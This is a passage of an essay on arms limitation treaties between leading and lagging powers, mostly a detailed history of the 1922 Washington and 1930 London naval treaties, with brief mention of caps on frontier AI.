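# Arms limitation treaties between leading and lagging powers, and what they imply for limits on frontier AI

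## What a treaty does to a lead

In an arms limitation treaty, states accept limits on the weapons they may own, build or test. Such treaties are a form of arms control, which *An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen 2002) defines broadly enough to cover any agreement that regulates states' military capability "or potential". *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn 2025) gives the usual aims as making war less likely, making it less violent if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. Since 1922 the great powers have signed arms limitation treaties on battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and warheads.

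Usually one party to an arms limitation treaty, the leader, was ahead in the capability under negotiation, and another, the follower, was behind but able to gain ground. It is hard to see why both would sign. If the leader stops while the follower still has room to build, the gap closes, and if both stop, the follower gives up its chance to catch up.

Larsen calls arms control counterintuitive for a related reason. A state that signs makes its security depend partly on the cooperation of a likely enemy, and often accepts fewer weapons than a strict assessment of the threat would justify. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds it hard to imagine a state concluding an agreement that puts it at a disadvantage, but lists several ways this could happen. Proposals to cap frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, raise the same puzzle. War on the Rocks' *When the world's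 at stake* points out a further difficulty: in a race for a lasting monopoly, there may be no accepted parity on which to base restraint.

States also disagree about what to limit. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003) notes that they usually prefer to restrict the arms in which others have the advantage. A leader and a follower therefore tend to want different treaties, and the form of the limit determines much of what happens to the lead.

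### Four forms of limit

A fixed-ratio treaty gives the parties different ceilings in a set proportion. The best-known case is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which capped replacement tonnage in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3 (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). A freeze also fixes a ratio, because it caps each party at what it holds when the freeze begins.

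An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for all parties, whatever they hold when they sign. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence bases each, later reduced to one. A state below an equal ceiling may build up to it, so the treaty can permit a good deal of arming. Daase and Kuhn write that, in extreme cases, arms control may include rearmament to restore a balance. Such a balance, a rough equality in the limited capability, is called parity.

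A two-class treaty lets some states keep what it forbids to the others. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may have nuclear weapons and every other member promises not to acquire them. Daase and Kuhn regard all non-proliferation as asymmetric in this way, dividing states into "haves" and "have nots", and say it maintains the power of the possessors over everyone else. These terms are harsher than a fixed ratio like the one that let Japan keep ten capital ships in 1922, because non-nuclear members of the NPT may not keep any warheads.

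An activity ban forbids an act without limiting the number of weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear test explosions but does not require a state to give up any warheads. The effect of such a ban on a lead depends on which side needs the forbidden act more.

Treaties can mix these forms. The Washington treaty set unequal totals but also an equal limit of 35,000 tons on any new capital ship.

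### An illustration: 100 units against 40

Suppose the leader has 100 units of some capability and adds 4 a year, while the follower has 40 and adds 10 a year. The gap of 60 units shrinks by 6 a year, so without a treaty the follower catches up after ten years, when both have 140, and then moves ahead.

The table gives the holdings of leader and follower, in that order, under four arrangements.

| Year | No treaty | Freeze now | Freeze in year 5 | Equal ceiling of 120 |
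|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 |
| 5 | 120 / 90 | 100 / 40 | 120 / 90 | 120 / 90 |
| 8 | 132 / 120 | 100 / 40 | 120 / 90 | 120 / 120 |
| 10 | 140 / 140 | 100 / 40 | 120 / 90 | 120 / 120 |
| 15 | 160 / 190 | 100 / 40 | 120 / 90 | 120 / 120 |

A freeze now holds the follower at 40% of the leader's strength, while the same freeze five years later holds it at 75%. The leader therefore gains from freezing early and the follower from waiting, even if both want a freeze in the end. This is an example of a tension that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to the economist Thomas Schelling, in which both sides would benefit from a deal, but each wants the best terms it can get, and holding out for them can prevent a deal.

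Announcing the freeze date in advance makes matters worse because it rewards building faster before then. If the follower raised its additions from 10 to 14 units a year until the year-5 freeze, it would stop at 110 units, or 92% of the leader's 120. Something similar happened with nuclear testing in 1958. In March, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The moratorium took hold seven months later, after what CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls "many hurried tests".

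An equal ceiling of 120 units stops the leader in year 5 but lets the follower keep building until it reaches parity in year 8, two years sooner than with no treaty. In general, the follower reaches a ceiling of C units in year (C − 40)/10. Any ceiling from 100 up to 140 therefore speeds its catch-up, and a ceiling of 100, which stops the leader at once, brings parity in year 6. A ceiling above 140 does not change the date, because the follower catches up before either side reaches the ceiling.

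The bottom row suggests one reason a leader would accept that. Without a treaty, the leader is 30 units behind by year 15. With the ceiling, it is never behind, and it stops paying for 4 new units a year. A leader may be willing to give up two years of lead if it expects its rival to overtake it, but it will not if it expects the rival to slow down or could easily double its own rate.

A fixed ratio can do more for the leader than a freeze on the same date. If the ceilings are 120 for the leader and 72 for the follower, a ratio of 5:3, the follower reaches its limit shortly after year 3, with about 64% of the leader's strength. The leader keeps building until year 5, and the follower falls back to 60% of the leader's strength, where it stays. Here the treaty locks in an advantage that would otherwise shrink.

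An activity ban affects yearly additions instead of totals. If a ban on testing cut the follower's additions from 10 to 6 and the leader's only from 4 to 3, the gap would close by 3 units a year and parity would take twenty years instead of ten. If the leader depended more on the tests, and its additions fell from 4 to 1 while the follower's fell from 10 to 8, parity would take just under nine years. A two-class treaty suits followers that have not yet started, so it hardly fits this example, where the follower would have to give up all 40 of its units.

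The history of nuclear freeze proposals fits the arithmetic fairly well, since in both 1964 and 1982 the government that believed itself behind declined. In 1964 the United States, then well ahead, offered a freeze on strategic missiles, bombers and defences. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the Soviet Union refused on the ground that it would be stuck in a position of inferiority. In 1982 President Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because of what he called a Soviet "definite margin of superiority", and backed a freeze that would follow reductions to equal levels. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted the freeze as soon as talks began.

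Two refusals are weak evidence, and the 1964 refusal has another possible explanation. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the 1964 talks failed because neither side could yet check the other's forces from outside, and that similar limits became possible in 1972 because satellites could by then do this. Both explanations could be true, since a state in second place has less reason to sign a treaty, and any state has little reason to sign one it cannot check.

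The 1982 dispute also shows a weakness in the illustration, which assumes that everyone agrees on the count. American supporters of the freeze saw parity because the Soviet Union had more and larger missiles, but the United States had more warheads and many more bombers. The administration saw a dangerous deficit in land-based missiles. Supporters added that each country could already destroy the other's cities many times over, so the exact ratio mattered less than the administration thought. A country with forty per cent of its rival's battleships may lose a war at sea, but the same ratio of warheads may be enough to deter the rival.

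### Ways around a limit

Even with an agreed count, a treaty covers only some of what a state can do, so the state can move effort from what the treaty limits to what it leaves free. This is called substitution. The Washington treaty, for example, capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but for other warships it set only a maximum of 10,000 tons per ship and a limit on guns, so a navy could build as many cruisers as its government would pay for. Tulliu and Schmalberger list substitution among the standing criticisms of arms control, since states may steer the race towards areas that no rule covers. Both sides in the American freeze debate used this argument. Supporters said that a partial freeze would let the race continue, or even accelerate, in the permitted systems. Critics replied that the comprehensive freeze, as its supporters first drew it up, had the same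 gap, because it would stop new American bombers and submarine missiles while Soviet air defences and anti-submarine forces kept improving.

Latent capacity is what a state could build if it chose to, and yearly additions are a rough guide to it. In the illustration, the leader holds 100 and the follower 40, but the follower has more latent capacity by this measure because it adds 10 a year and the leader adds 4. A freeze stops the additions but, at least at first, leaves the factories and skilled people in place. Between the world wars, worry about latent capacity helped keep armies and air forces out of the naval agreements. Conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to making bombers.

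Latent capacity matters most when a treaty fails. Breakout means leaving or breaking a treaty and then building fast beyond its limits. The Global Security Institute's *Glossary* applies the word to an agreement abolishing nuclear weapons, where a violator, whether cheating secretly or openly, would become the only nuclear power. Under limits short of abolition, the danger depends on the form of the limit. Suppose both sides return to their earlier building rates when the treaty ends. If the treaty froze the leader at 100 and the follower at 40, the follower still needs ten years to draw level. If it froze them at 120 and 90, the follower needs five. If it held both to an equal ceiling, the follower is ahead within the first year. The leader's margin under a treaty therefore consists partly of the time the follower would need to catch up after the treaty ended.

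A treaty's withdrawal clause sets out how a party may lawfully end its obligations. The Washington treaty ran to the end of 1936, and any power could end it for everyone at that point by giving two years' notice. Two years was a useful warning when a battleship took years to build. The ABM Treaty allowed a party to withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, and Maurer finds that the American officials who insisted on this wording hoped to deploy better defences one day. Article X of the NPT also allows withdrawal. Iran has threatened to use it to stop Britain, France and Germany from triggering the return of United Nations sanctions, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026). The threat failed, but it shows that a state can use the right to leave as a bargaining tool while staying in the treaty.

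If the lagging power breaks out secretly, the leader does not know that it should start building again. In the illustration, each year of undetected cheating closes the gap by 10 units instead of 6. To verify that others comply, parties use satellites, spies, data exchanges and inspectors on the ground. Tulliu and Schmalberger write that before the Second World War, governments relied mostly on trust.

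Coe and Vaynman work out how much checking a deal needs. In their model one state could arm in secret and another watches it. The first state will keep to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, G is the value of success compared with being caught, and k is the programme's cost. The left side represents the risk. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. The cheating state loses it if monitoring catches the programme in time, which has probability τ, or if the programme succeeds and everyone can see the result. δ discounts the future. τ has to be higher when a state can arm faster or when a successful programme would change the balance more.

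More inspection raises τ, but Coe and Vaynman's main point is that it often cannot rescue a deal, because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can also see where it is weak. Beyond some level of access, the inspected state is safer without the treaty. Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because the office in charge of hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein's life. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely give enough access to reassure the other side.

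Large warships avoided the problem because they took years to build, mostly in the open. France believed in the early 1920s that nobody could lay a keel and prepare a dockyard without the world knowing. The naval powers could therefore limit capital ships without admitting inspectors.

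## The Washington treaty of 1922 and the 5:5:3 ratio

When the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, Britain still had the largest fleet of finished capital ships. The United States was building fast enough to overtake it, and Japan was trying to keep up with the United States. The United States was therefore behind Britain but ahead of Japan. The treaty of February 1922 set an equal ceiling for Britain and the United States and held Japan to 60% of it.

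### Three building programmes

The American programme of 1916 called for 156 vessels, including 16 capital ships, according to Thomas Buckley's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). By autumn 1921 the United States had finished one of the 16, and the other 15 were between 4% and 86% complete. Japan's "eight-eight" programme called for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had stopped building capital ships at the end of the First World War and cancelled three sister ships of the 41,200-ton *Hood*, hoping that the Americans would slow down too, but they kept building. In the winter of 1920-21 David Lloyd George's government reluctantly decided to compete, and it later ordered four ships larger than the *Hood*.

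Buckley cites an estimate that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all finished their programmes, their capital-ship tonnage would have been in the ratio 10:11:9 in 1928. Japan would then have had 90% of American tonnage, rather than the 60% it accepted in Washington.

Japan probably could not have paid for this. It was spending nearly half of its national revenue on its navy, while the United States was spending less than a tenth of its federal revenue, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922). Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and architect of the eight-eight programme, had told a parliamentary committee in February 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" a contest with the United States.

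Britain owed a huge war debt to American lenders, and its Admiralty projected that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race. Admiral Jellicoe, sent round the world by the government to survey the empire's naval needs, wanted 16 capital ships in the Pacific to contain Japan, at a running cost of £14 million a year.

The United States had come out of the war as a creditor and could best afford to build, but it was uncertain whether Congress would vote the money. Senator William Borah had proposed that all three countries halve their programmes, and the public wanted lower taxes.

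### Hughes's opening offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November by offering to scrap the United States' 1916 ships. Most naval officers had expected a treaty that would let the country finish those ships and regulate what came afterwards. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes argued that regulating the competition would not work, because each programme gives a rival grounds for another, and that the only way out was "to end it now".

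Hughes's plan had four principles. The powers would abandon all capital-ship building programmes, scrap some older ships, use existing strength as the general guide to what each could keep, and measure navies by capital-ship tonnage, with smaller warships in proportion. They would build no new capital ships for at least ten years. Hughes then named the ships that each country should give up.

| | New ships to scrap or cancel | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
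|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

The total came to 1,878,043 tons, the Associated Press reported that day in The Tampa Times. Japan would also drop eight more ships it had planned but not begun. The United States had already spent over $330 million on its 15 new ships.

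Japan's existing strength relative to the United States depended on whether unfinished ships counted. On Hughes's figures, Japan's finished capital ships came to about 63% of American tonnage, or 68% with the battleship *Mutsu*, which the Japanese were hurrying to complete. Including every ship under construction in both countries at full tonnage lowered Japan's figure to about 56%. Hughes gave credit for work already done on unfinished ships, which favoured the United States. His 60% lay between the 56% and 63% figures, and the 70% that Japan wanted was close to the 68% it would have with the *Mutsu*.

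He also proposed tonnage limits for smaller warships in the same 5:5:3 ratio. The United States and Britain would each be allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and Japan 270,000, with similar limits on submarines and aircraft carriers. He left out naval aircraft because a country could easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use.

### The terms of the treaty

The final terms kept the ratio for capital ships and carriers but dropped the total tonnage limits for other types of ship (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

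| | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ships retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22, later 20 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

The capital-ship ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, meaning the tonnage each power could have after replacing its old ships. Until then, each kept the ships named on a list. After the exchanges over the *Mutsu*, Britain would have 558,950 tons, the United States 525,850 and Japan 301,320, about 57% of the American total.

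The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each and guns to a calibre of 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no power could lay down a capital ship until November 1931, and after that it could replace a ship only once the old one was 20 years old. Powers could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an existing ship. Each party had to make its surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty coming into force, and finish disposing of them within eighteen. For each replacement ship, it had to tell the others the ship's size and the dates of keel-laying and completion.

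The carrier ceilings were far higher than the 80,000 tons Hughes had first offered the United States and Britain. A carrier could normally displace 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could use hulls it would otherwise have to scrap. As the U.S. Navy notes in its history of the treaty, existing ships used nearly all of the capital-ship allowances but almost none of the carrier allowances. The treaty's terms thus encouraged navies to build carriers instead of capital ships, and the United States converted two battlecruisers from its 1916 programme into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

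The proposed limits on each navy's total cruisers, destroyers and submarines failed largely because of France. It had wanted as many capital ships as Japan and resented parity with Italy, but it had no large building programme under way to bargain with and could not afford one. It gave way on capital ships but refused any limit on the number of its smaller warships.

### Why Japan wanted 70%

Japanese planners assumed that an American fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet, so the attack should fail if Japan's fleet was more than 67% as strong as the American one. At 70%, the American advantage would be 1.43 and the attack should fail, while at 60% it would be 1.67 and the attack could succeed. Even a compromise at 65% would have left the Americans with an advantage of 1.54.

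The disagreement was small in tonnage. Seventy per cent of 525,000 tons is 367,500, only 52,500 more than Japan received, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. But the historian Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that war games and manoeuvres had made 70% an obsession in the Japanese navy, whose officers believed those few ships would decide whether they won or lost.

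American planners used the same rule. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the chief of naval operations, said the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan. Tokyo knew this because it had obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan in October 1920. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the senior naval expert in the Japanese delegation, thought it natural that two staffs with the same premises and reliable data should reach the same conclusion. But this shared conclusion also kept the two sides from agreeing on a ratio, because any ratio that made Japan feel safe made the American war plan unworkable.

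The American navy had wanted a larger lead over Japan than the 5:3 ratio gave it. Its General Board, a panel of senior advisers, had asked for a fleet twice the size of Japan's, which would have held Japan to 50% of American strength instead of 60%.

The 1.5 rule left out distance. An American fleet would have to steam 7,000 miles to the Philippines, and it had no main base for repair and supply west of Hawaii. With Japan at 60% of American strength, losing a tenth of the fleet on the way would reduce the American advantage from 1.67 to 1.5, the minimum for an attack. A fortified base at Guam or Manila would have made such losses less likely and easier to repair. Bases could therefore matter as much as the disputed 10%, and Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, thought they mattered more.

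### How the powers settled on 60%

Asada writes that Hughes's speech left Kato dumbfounded, but that Kato decided at once that Japan had no choice except to accept the proposal. Kato still argued for a 70% ratio, and he needed something to show for giving it up.

The Americans soon knew roughly what ratio Japan would accept. Herbert Yardley, who ran a secret codebreaking bureau for the State and War Departments, recounts in his memoir *The American Black Chamber* (1931) that his staff were reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. In the most useful one, dated 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and the United States. They were to press for 70% and fall back to 65% if necessary. As a last resort, they could accept 60% in return for a guarantee that the Pacific defences would be reduced or at least stay as they were.

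Kato raised the fortifications with the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on 1 December, and with Balfour and Hughes together the next day. He said he believed Japan was entitled to 70%, but asked them how he could justify 60% to his own people. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Kato's remarks come from the minutes, which an official read out at a State Department meeting in 1936 and Robert Pell copied into his *Memorandum of Conversation*.

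On 1 December Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested instead that if either country decided to fortify, the other could leave the naval agreement. By the next day he was willing to consider Kato's idea, provided that Japan accepted the whole package, including the 60% ratio, and that the limits were mutual.

The minutes do not show whether the telegram changed his mind. From it he would have learned that he could refuse 65% without wrecking the conference, and that the request for a freeze on fortifications was the one to take seriously. The disputed 5% of the American ceiling was 26,250 tons, less than one modern battleship, so the codebreakers probably gained the United States little advantage in ships. Kato had decided to accept the American proposal more than two weeks before Tokyo sent the telegram, so the telegram also cannot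 explain why Japan was willing to settle.

Hughes had put the *Mutsu* on the list for scrapping, but Kato protested that it had already steamed 500 miles under its own power and had entered service in the last few days of November. He argued that the Japanese public would not understand its destruction. A cable of 14 December in the newspaper archive Papers Past reported that Balfour had agreed to let Japan keep the ship if the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older tonnage in compensation. Japan gave up the old battleship *Settsu*. The United States completed two more ships of the *West Virginia* class and scrapped two older ones, and Britain gained the right to build two new ships and scrapped four.

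The exchange left Japan weaker relative to its rivals. Hughes's first plan would have left Japan and the United States with one 16-inch-gun battleship each and Britain with none. Now Japan had two, the United States had three, and Britain would have two once it finished its new ships. Kato had saved a ship that mattered at home by accepting four new ones in rival fleets.

### Article XIX and the end of the alliance

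Article XIX gave Kato most of what he had asked for on fortifications. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in listed Pacific territories, or to improve the repair facilities and coast defences already there. The restrictions covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians for the United States, and Formosa, the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups for Japan. Hawaii and the islands off the American coast were exempt. The British restrictions applied only east of the 110th meridian, so they did not cover Singapore, where Britain later built its main eastern base.

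In Goldstein and Maurer's edited volume, John H. Maurer (not the Maurer who wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*) concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. William Braisted says in the same volume that American naval officers found Article XIX's base restrictions the truly stunning part of the treaty. The officers eventually defended the 5:5:3 ratio, but they were still trying to overcome the base restrictions when the Second World War began.

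It is less clear that the United States gave up anything it would have built. The army and navy had listed a fleet base at Guam as a priority in 1920, but Congress had never funded a main base west of Hawaii. The participants in the 1936 meeting disagreed about this too. According to Pell's memorandum, Norman Davis, an American negotiator, said the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability. Admiral William Standley observed that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years and failed to fortify them. Even an unlikely base at Guam was a serious danger to Japan, so the American promise not to build one was valuable to Japan even though the United States gave up little by making it.

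The American position also depended on the alliance that Britain and Japan had signed in 1902. With the alliance in place, a 5:5:3 ratio meant that 525,000 American tons could have faced 840,000 British and Japanese tons. The General Board said that if the alliance continued, it wanted a fleet equal to the British and Japanese fleets combined.

Britain and Japan had both wanted to renew the alliance, although Canada, which feared American retaliation in a crisis, pressed Britain to let it go. The alliance would have continued past 1921 until a party gave twelve months' notice, according to a ruling by the Lord Chancellor recorded in an official statement in the National Library of New Zealand. Ending it was therefore a choice, and a real concession by both partners. The Four-Power Treaty of December 1921 replaced it with a much weaker promise by the United States, Britain, Japan and France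 to support the status quo in the Pacific. American planners still prepared for a war against Britain and Japan together, though they thought it less likely than one against Japan alone.

### Why each power signed

Britain gave up its long-held supremacy at sea by accepting equality with the United States. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had said that he would rather resign than surrender that supremacy to the Americans, and Lloyd George told friends that "he would pawn his shirt" to prevent American dominance. But an equal ceiling was a good bargain for a leader in Britain's position. The ships of the American 1916 programme would have outclassed most of the British fleet, and the realistic alternative to equality was to build 8 to 12 new capital ships with borrowed money, against a country that could build more.

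Britain also agreed to parity only in capital ships and carriers. It meant to stay ahead in cruisers, which it needed to protect its trade routes. Beatty thought the treaty endangered Britain's shipbuilding capacity more than its fleet. His main objection to the building holiday was that ten idle years would ruin the shipyards and leave Britain unable to rearm quickly.

The historian Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history" and thought Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built the ships. Britain would then have been in a naval race against the United States, its largest creditor, and would have relied mainly on Japan for support.

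The United States had the greatest latent capacity to build warships and gave up the most tonnage. It could probably have won the race, so a simple wish to preserve a shrinking lead does not explain the offer. Buckley thinks that the government had no prospect of getting the money to finish its ships, and so had good reason to trade them away while other powers still expected them to be completed. In return it received parity with Britain, a limit on Japan and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance. He judges that it gained more relative security by limiting its competitors than it could have by building.

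President Warren Harding told a journalist that he would first talk sweetly to the other powers, and that if they did not agree the United States would race. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, a member of the American delegation, did not believe "for a moment" that Britain or Japan would accept the offer. A refusal would have put the blame on them and helped Harding get the ships through Congress. The offer was therefore useful to him whether it succeeded or failed, which may be why it was so bold.

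Japan feared the United States' latent industrial capacity, and its two leading admirals drew opposite conclusions from it. Kato Tomosaburo reasoned that Japan could never match American industry, so it should keep a fleet it could afford, stop the naval race and avoid war through diplomacy. Kato Kanji reasoned that Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime because it had to win early with the ships it already had, while the United States could turn its factories to war production after fighting began. By his reasoning, an equal limit on ships would still favour the richer country.

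The minister prevailed because he overruled his subordinates and secured the government's approval through a private line to Tokyo. The prospect of savings also helped. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told parliament that "because of the Washington Conference" Japan could cut military spending and have a little surplus. Kato Kanji was not persuaded. On the day Japan accepted 60%, he was seen in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned, war with America had begun. His followers on the Naval General Staff would demand 70% again when the powers negotiated limits on cruisers.

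### Would they have stopped anyway?

Bruce Berkowitz argues in *Calculated Risks* that the treaty may have been irrelevant, since domestic politics in all three countries had already ruled out heavy spending on battleships. Good evidence supports part of this. Kato had doubted the eight-eight programme since 1919, Lloyd George wanted to cut spending, and in the years after the conference Congress did not even pay for the fleet the treaty allowed. The 10:11:9 projection for 1928 therefore probably overstates what the treaty prevented.

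A country short of money still has to decide which ships to give up, and whether to stop building while a rival continues. Britain cancelled ships after the war, expecting the United States to follow, and two years later it was preparing to build again because the United States had not. Lloyd George had also sought an agreement at the Paris peace conference in 1919 and then through a special mission to Washington, but failed both times.

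In his reply to Berkowitz, Maurer adds that before Hughes spoke, governments expected a managed build-up. Beatty assumed that the Americans would finish the ships they had laid down, and Japanese planners were considering reduced programmes of eight battleships with four or six battlecruisers. The governments could have signed a treaty with much higher ceilings and called it a success. Domestic pressure made some limit likely in 1921, but it did not determine a ratio of 5:5:3 or an immediate halt.

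Waiting would also have made it harder to stop building. Maurer estimates that three American battleships could have been ready within another 18 months, and that after a further year of work seven other American capital ships would have been more than half built. Japan expected to complete the battleships *Tosa* and *Kaga* in 1922. The dispute over the *Mutsu* alone had nearly prevented an agreement, and by the end of that year each government would have had several ships like it that it wanted to keep.

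## Revision and collapse of the naval ratios, 1927 to 1936

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, and navies soon began building cruisers to its maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. As Hall (1982) writes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, designers wanted the most powerful ship that would still fall outside the capital-ship rules. An American naval constructor, Captain Van Keuren, later called these cruisers "an artificial type", because their designers had given up armour to fit high speed and heavy guns into 10,000 tons.

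France and Japan in particular used this freedom to compensate for their small battleship quotas, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000, according to Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy. Japan therefore had 138% of American strength in modern cruisers, although the treaty held it to 60% in battleships.

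### The failure at Geneva

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. The other three met from 20 June to 4 August and failed to agree, mainly because Britain and the United States quarrelled.

Britain wanted 70 cruisers, made up of 15 heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns and 55 light cruisers with 6-inch guns. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) describes how Admiral Jellicoe explained the figure to the conference. He said a fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so 15 capital ships required 25. That left 45 to protect trade, of which 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any moment. The remaining 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, about 2,500 miles each. Jellicoe admitted that even this would not keep raiders off the routes, and Fanning remarks that by such reasoning no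 number would have been enough.

The United States wanted equality with Britain at a total of 300,000 to 400,000 tons, and the right to build 25 heavy cruisers. British delegates would not go below 465,000 tons for the period to 1936. The two sides disagreed as much about gun size as about the total. At equal tonnage, an American fleet of 8-inch ships would outgun a British fleet made up mostly of light cruisers. Britain therefore accepted parity in principle but kept attaching conditions to it. The British thought American needs were small, and Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that the Americans were entitled to whatever parity "their needs require".

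In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise. Britain and the United States could each have up to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 325,000, or 65% as much. Britain and the United States would have 12 heavy cruisers each and Japan 8. The Americans objected to Japan's larger share, to the 6-inch gun limit on the other cruisers, and to an allowance for old ships that suited the other two navies better. The British cabinet also disliked the compromise. It called its delegates home for talks and insisted on the 6-inch limit. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the delegates, resigned after the conference broke up.

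Contemporaries partly blamed William Shearer, a lobbyist whom American shipbuilders had secretly hired to stir up the press at Geneva. Fanning thinks Shearer made little difference and the real problem was a lack of will, since neither Coolidge nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, wanted an agreement enough to overrule his admirals. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, attributed the failure to the United States having nothing to offer. It had 15 unfinished capital ships to scrap in 1921, but it was behind in cruisers and was asking countries that had already built theirs to come down to a level it had not reached.

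Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald took office in 1929, and both wanted a treaty. By 1930 the United States and Britain had also come close to a cruiser race, which the United States could better afford.

### The London terms of 1930

Britain and the United States settled most of their quarrel before the London conference opened in January 1930. Britain accepted 339,000 tons of cruisers, over a quarter less than its 1927 minimum, and the Americans lowered their demand from 25 heavy cruisers to 18. Several American officers now had doubts about the heavy cruiser, which helped. Van Keuren argued that two or more ships with 6-inch guns, which could fire faster, would beat a ship with 8-inch guns if they got close enough.

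The treaty of 22 April 1930 set the following limits, in tons, for the end of 1936. The limits come from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the totals and percentages are calculated from them.

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
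| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan had demanded 70% of American tonnage, and its total fell short of that by 1,290 tons, less than the tonnage of one large destroyer. But the equal ceiling for submarines raised Japan's share considerably, and without submarines it was 66.4%. In heavy cruisers, which all three navies regarded as close to capital ships, Japan's share was about 60%. The powers also cut their battleships to 15 each for the United States and Britain and 9 for Japan, which kept the Washington ratio, and put off building new ones until the end of 1936.

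A 60% limit in every class would have been hard to impose on Japan. Hall points out that Japan already had more than 60% of British or American numbers in several classes, so it would have had to scrap ships while its rivals scrapped none.

A fixed ratio also gives the leader's allies a reason to keep the leader's quota down. The American navy had wanted 21 heavy cruisers. Senator David Reed, a delegate at London, told the Senate that Australia and New Zealand had refused to sign on those terms because Japan's quota would have risen too (Papers Past, *Naval Treaty*). Raising the American quota from 18 to 21 would have raised Japan's from 12 to 14, and the two dominions were much closer to Japan than the United States was.

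France and Italy stayed outside these limits because Italy insisted on parity with France and France refused. Britain was therefore close to two navies that could build freely, so Article 21 allowed a party to exceed its quota if new ships built by a country outside the limits endangered its security. The other two parties could then build in proportion. Britain never used the clause, although France kept more than 80,000 tons of submarines compared with Britain's 52,700.

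### Fifteen American cruisers instead of eighteen

Heavy cruisers were the hardest point to settle. The Japanese navy and its supporters had campaigned at home for 70%, and the Americans and British would not move from 60%. On 18 February Joseph Cotton, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the United States keep its right to 18 heavy cruisers but finish only 15 while the treaty was in force. Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, built a compromise on this idea. The United States also gave way on light cruisers and submarines, and then let Tokyo know that it might sign with Britain alone.

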